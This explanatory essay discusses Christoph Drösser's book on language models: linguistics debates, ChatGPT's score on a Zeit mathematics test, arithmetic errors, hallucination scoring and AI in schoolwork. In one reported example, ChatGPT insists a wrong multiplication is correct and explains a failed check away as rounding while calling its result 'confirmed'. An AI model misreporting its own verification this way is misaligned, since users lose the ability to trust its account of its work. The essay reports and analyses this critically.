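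The likeness is limited, because someone who says "Fine, thanks" automatically can still stop and think about the question, and has a state of health to report. But the likeness helps explain the 2025 experiment. People rely most on ready-made phrases in small talk, so an interrogator who sticks to it gives a machine its best chance of passing as human.

### What the models show about human language

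In his August 2025 interview with Steven Piantadosi, Drösser turned from what models understand to what they can teach us about language. Piantadosi's position is much more combative than anything in the Duden book.

Noam Chomsky's school, the most influential in modern linguistics, describes language through abstract rules and structures, and holds that children are born with some of what they need to learn it. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that machine learning has bypassed this whole framework. He considers language models genuine theories of language, related to approaches based on graded tendencies and memorised constructions, and thinks they undermine strong claims that language is innate.

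Chomsky and two co-authors gave their opinion of ChatGPT in The New York Times in March 2023. Luohan Academy quotes their view that the correct explanations of language are complicated and that nobody can learn them "just by marinating in big data". They have a point, despite the success Piantadosi describes, because a system can produce perfect sentences without helping us understand why human languages have the form they do.

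Fluent language models are powerful evidence against the claim that no learner could pick up grammar from examples without innate rules of grammar. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that children have such rules, because the models needed vastly more words than any child hears. The Chomskyans' best evidence is that children learn from so few examples, as the baby in Drösser's grounding argument does.

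Other linguists reject both camps. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) calls it short-sighted to dismiss the models, since they learn nontrivial aspects of linguistic structure and should change how we think about language. But it also calls it short-sighted to rebuild the theory of language on neural networks, as Piantadosi wants, because that would throw out discoveries that linguists spent decades making. This middle position is the most convincing of the three, because researchers needed linguists' notions of verb and subject to recognise that some attention heads link the two.

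## What the models can do and where they fail

Drösser finds the mathematical abilities of language models "sometimes astonishing". His main evidence is a mathematics test he helped develop for Die Zeit, on which ChatGPT did better than 92 percent of Germans.

### The Zeit mathematics test

Drösser doesn't name the test, but it is almost certainly the one in Stiftung Rechnen's *Studie Bürgerkompetenz Rechnen* (2013), a survey of everyday mathematics that the foundation ran with Die Zeit and two universities. Ulrich Kortenkamp and Anselm Lambert, who compiled the tasks, also call it the "ZEIT-Mathetest" in the subtitle of *So rechnet Deutschland* (2014). The test includes a chart of the gold price, which Drösser says ChatGPT managed to read. The polling company forsa gave the 27 tasks to 1,027 people aged 18 to 65.

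| Task | Right answer | Share who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Add 79 and 25 | 104 | 97% |
| A train leaves at 8:58 and arrives at 15:28. How long is the journey? | 6 h 30 min | 76% |
| How many buckets of paint, each enough for 30 m², for the walls and ceiling of a 5 × 6 m cellar 2.5 m high? | 3 | 52% |
| What happens to a cube's volume if its edges double in length? | It grows eightfold | 33% |
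| In which year did gold cost $750 an ounce? (from a chart) | 2007 | 31% |
| How much longer do 240 km take at 100 km/h than at 120 km/h? | 24 minutes | 28% |

Some tasks have two parts, so there are 30 answers, and the average success rate across them is about 65 percent. The foundation gives the rate for each task but not the spread of total scores, so nobody can check the 92 percent against its figures. Drösser doesn't say when he ran the test or which model version he used. The examples in the same chapter come from version 4.0, and OpenAI only began letting ChatGPT users upload pictures in September 2023, so he probably used GPT-4 in the months before the book went to print. If so, he compared GPT-4 with people who had taken the test ten years earlier.

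Drösser stresses that most of the tasks were word problems, in which people had to work out the calculation from a sometimes complicated description. In the last task in the table, for example, the journey takes 2.4 hours at the lower speed and 2 hours at the higher one, a difference of 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. The arithmetic is easy, but more than half of the respondents gave a wrong answer, most often 40 or 20 minutes. ChatGPT's result is therefore mainly evidence that it could turn everyday German into the right calculation more reliably than most adults could.

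The result may slightly overstate ChatGPT's lead. The foundation published the tasks with the answers, so both may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The respondents also had little reason to make an effort. On a question about when an economical refrigerator pays for itself, 32 percent gave no answer, so some of ChatGPT's lead comes from always answering.

GPT-4 ranks very differently on other tests from the period. *Putting AI to the test* compares it with 15-year-olds on tasks from PISA, the international school assessment. In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 percent of the mathematics tasks, while the students solved 51 percent on average. MINT Zirkel's *Is ChatGPT a Math Whiz?* (2024) puts GPT-4 in the 89th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test. "Better than 92 percent of Germans" is thus a result on one set of tasks and should not be read as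 a general ranking.

### "Dumb" mistakes in arithmetic

Drösser writes that the models still make "dumb" mistakes in plain arithmetic. ChatGPT got the digits right in the one multiplication in his Turing game, 634 times 226, but it made mistakes with longer numbers.

Kortenkamp, the co-author of the Zeit tasks, tried some of them in May 2024. In *Wieviel Mathe braucht der Mensch?* (2024), he describes asking ChatGPT for 57373784873 × 72838847733. It answered 4177439138507155293009, but the correct result is 4179040380230345742909. The answer looks plausible because it has the right length and its first three and last two digits are correct. When Kortenkamp asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT said yes. He then had it divide its product by one of the factors, which it did with a short Python program. The result differed from the other factor by almost 22 million. ChatGPT attributed the difference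 to rounding and said its product was confirmed.

By October 2024 the newest version immediately used Python for such calculations, and Kortenkamp found its answer nearly free of errors. It also suggested ways for a person to check a long multiplication, such as comparing remainders after division by nine or eleven. His example from May shows why it helps to know both. The two factors leave remainders of 8 and 6 when divided by nine, so the product must leave the same remainder as 8 × 6 = 48, which is 3. ChatGPT's wrong answer also leaves 3, so that check misses the error. Dividing by eleven reveals the error, because the remainder should be 5 but is 6.

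Drösser's contrast between ChatGPT's skill at word problems and its weakness at sums is a little too neat. Kortenkamp also gave ChatGPT a puzzle about an ant that walks around a square with sides of 200 metres, covering 200 metres each day and slipping back 100 each night. The task is to work out when the ant gets back to its starting point. ChatGPT divided 800 by 100 and answered eight days. But after six nights the ant is 600 metres along, and it walks the remaining 200 on the seventh day. ChatGPT accepted this only after Kortenkamp had pointed out that 600 and 200 make 800. It had done the simple arithmetic correctly but set up the wrong calculation, a step that Drösser's test had suggested it was good at.

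### Invented facts

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or invented. Drösser mentions this risk when he explains plug-ins, one of which connected ChatGPT to the search engine Bing. He writes that access to information from the internet reduces the risk. He is right, because the model can then draw on a text that contains the answer, though it can still pick a bad page or misread a good one.

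Monika Oertner, who teaches academic writing at the university of applied sciences in Konstanz, gives a much fuller account in *ChatGPT als Recherchetool?* (2024). She sorts 20 types of unreliable answer by whether they come from the training material, the generation process or the programming. For example, a model asked about the sights of Konstanz might happen to draw the unlikely token "Kaiser" and then wrongly say that the city has an imperial cathedral like the ones in Worms and Bamberg. She reports an error rate of about 40 percent for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a test on which people get 94 percent right. The test consists of questions chosen because many people answer them with a popular misconception, so the error rate is too high for ordinary questions.

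Chance can't be the whole explanation, because even a program that always took the most likely token would have to produce some date when asked for an obscure person's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. In OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

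Their second point is that most tests used afterwards reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, where t is that level of confidence. At 75 percent, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60 percent sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and does better to decline. One that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.2 points and should answer.

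The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency to guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so declining to answer keeps the rate down. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

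These figures are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on five and declines to answer the other five. Its rate is 50 percent. Another answers only 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines the other 54. Its rate is 10 percent, even though it gave more false answers than the first. The rate measures whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, so a user also needs to know how often it lacks the correct answer.

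### The end of the reflective essay

Within days of ChatGPT's release, teachers started warning that it meant the end of homework. Drösser takes the worry seriously for the "Besinnungsaufsatz", because the instructions for this kind of essay are practically a prompt. His own prompt asks whether children should get money for housework, lists the steps of the essay and tells ChatGPT to decide for or against at the end.

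ChatGPT rattles off the arguments, Drösser writes, but is "ein bisschen meinungsschwach" (a bit short on opinions) at the end. It takes no position on the death penalty, names no preferred party and avoids committing itself even on pocket money, where it concludes that parents could pay for special jobs but not for routine ones. Drösser rightly calls this answer sensible, though the prompt had asked for a decision. ChatGPT probably avoids taking sides because of its post-training, since a company with customers of every political persuasion has good reason to train its chatbot that way. A pupil could get around this by adding a sentence that tells ChatGPT which side to take.

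Some schools and universities responded to ChatGPT with a general ban. Drösser objects that a ban only makes sense if someone can check whether people obey it. Plagiarism software finds passages that match an existing text word for word, but ChatGPT writes new sentences. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool meant to recognise machine-written text, but withdrew it half a year later because of its low accuracy.

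Teachers could do little with OpenAI's detection tool, judging by the figures the company published at its launch. The tool flagged 26 percent of machine-written English texts as likely AI-written, but also 9 percent of texts written by people. If 20 pupils out of 100 had used ChatGPT, it would have caught about five of them and wrongly accused about seven of the other 80. OpenAI also warned that the tool worked significantly worse in languages other than English, so German teachers had even less reason to rely on it.

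Drösser calls the teachers who thought chatbots would make all learning impossible "die kleinen Sokratesse" (the little Socrateses), after Socrates' complaint about writing. He implies that their fear will prove just as unfounded. So far the evidence is mixed. Kortenkamp cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who surveyed American high school students before and after ChatGPT appeared, as evidence that cheating doesn't necessarily change. But Oertner describes a study from March 2023 in which 307 students in Stuttgart had to research set questions with ChatGPT, and most copied its output without checking it.

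The comparison with writing is also imperfect, because a notebook stores what someone has already thought, whereas ChatGPT can supply the argument that pupils were meant to practise working out in the essay. Socrates also complained in the *Phaedrus* that a written text can't answer questions. ChatGPT can, but Kortenkamp's multiplication example shows that its "yes" is unreliable when someone asks whether it is sure. Kortenkamp concludes that pupils must learn to check an answer without going back to the machine that gave it. This seems a better reply to those who worry about ChatGPT as Socrates worried about writing than the reminder that people have always worried about new technology.

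### The warning against "never"

Drösser warns against saying "never", and when he writes about arithmetic he claims only that the models "still" make dumb mistakes. Sybille Krämer's line about today's errors becoming tomorrow's advances soon came true for arithmetic. Within months of the book's publication, ChatGPT had largely stopped making such mistakes in Kortenkamp's example, though it did so by passing the calculation to another program.

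Kortenkamp was less cautious. He wrote in 2024 that AI itself cannot argue logically, partly because it works statistically. Ruhr University Bochum (2026) reported in June on a test in which Christian Stump and colleagues gave seven current models high-level mathematics problems. When 16 problems remained unsolved, the researchers put the questions three times to two "heavy-thinking" models, which solved 14 of the 16. It is hard to see how a system could do this without some form of logical argument.

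Drösser was talking about language, however, so linguistics is a closer test. *Large Linguistic Models* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, 2025) tested several models on the kind of exercises that linguistics students do, such as drawing the structure of a sentence or working out the sound rules of a language from a list of words. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the others and could analyse sentences with one clause nested inside another. The languages in the sound exercises were invented, so o1 couldn't have remembered the solutions. By 2025, then, at least one language model could analyse language as well as produce it.

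Oertner makes the strongest German case on the other side. She holds that some types of error, especially those that arise during generation itself, are "unbehebbar" (unfixable). If she means that no model will ever stop inventing facts entirely, nothing has refuted her. Even Gemini 4 Argon still guesses on 4 percent of the questions it can't answer correctly, and the argument about birthdays gives a reason to expect errors from any model that has to answer everything. But models can decline to answer, and the gap between 4 and 59 percent suggests that developers have considerable influence over how often their models make things up. "Unfixable" is a misleading word for an error that some developers have made rare. Krämer's line is too optimistic, because GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models of late 2026 and still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer.
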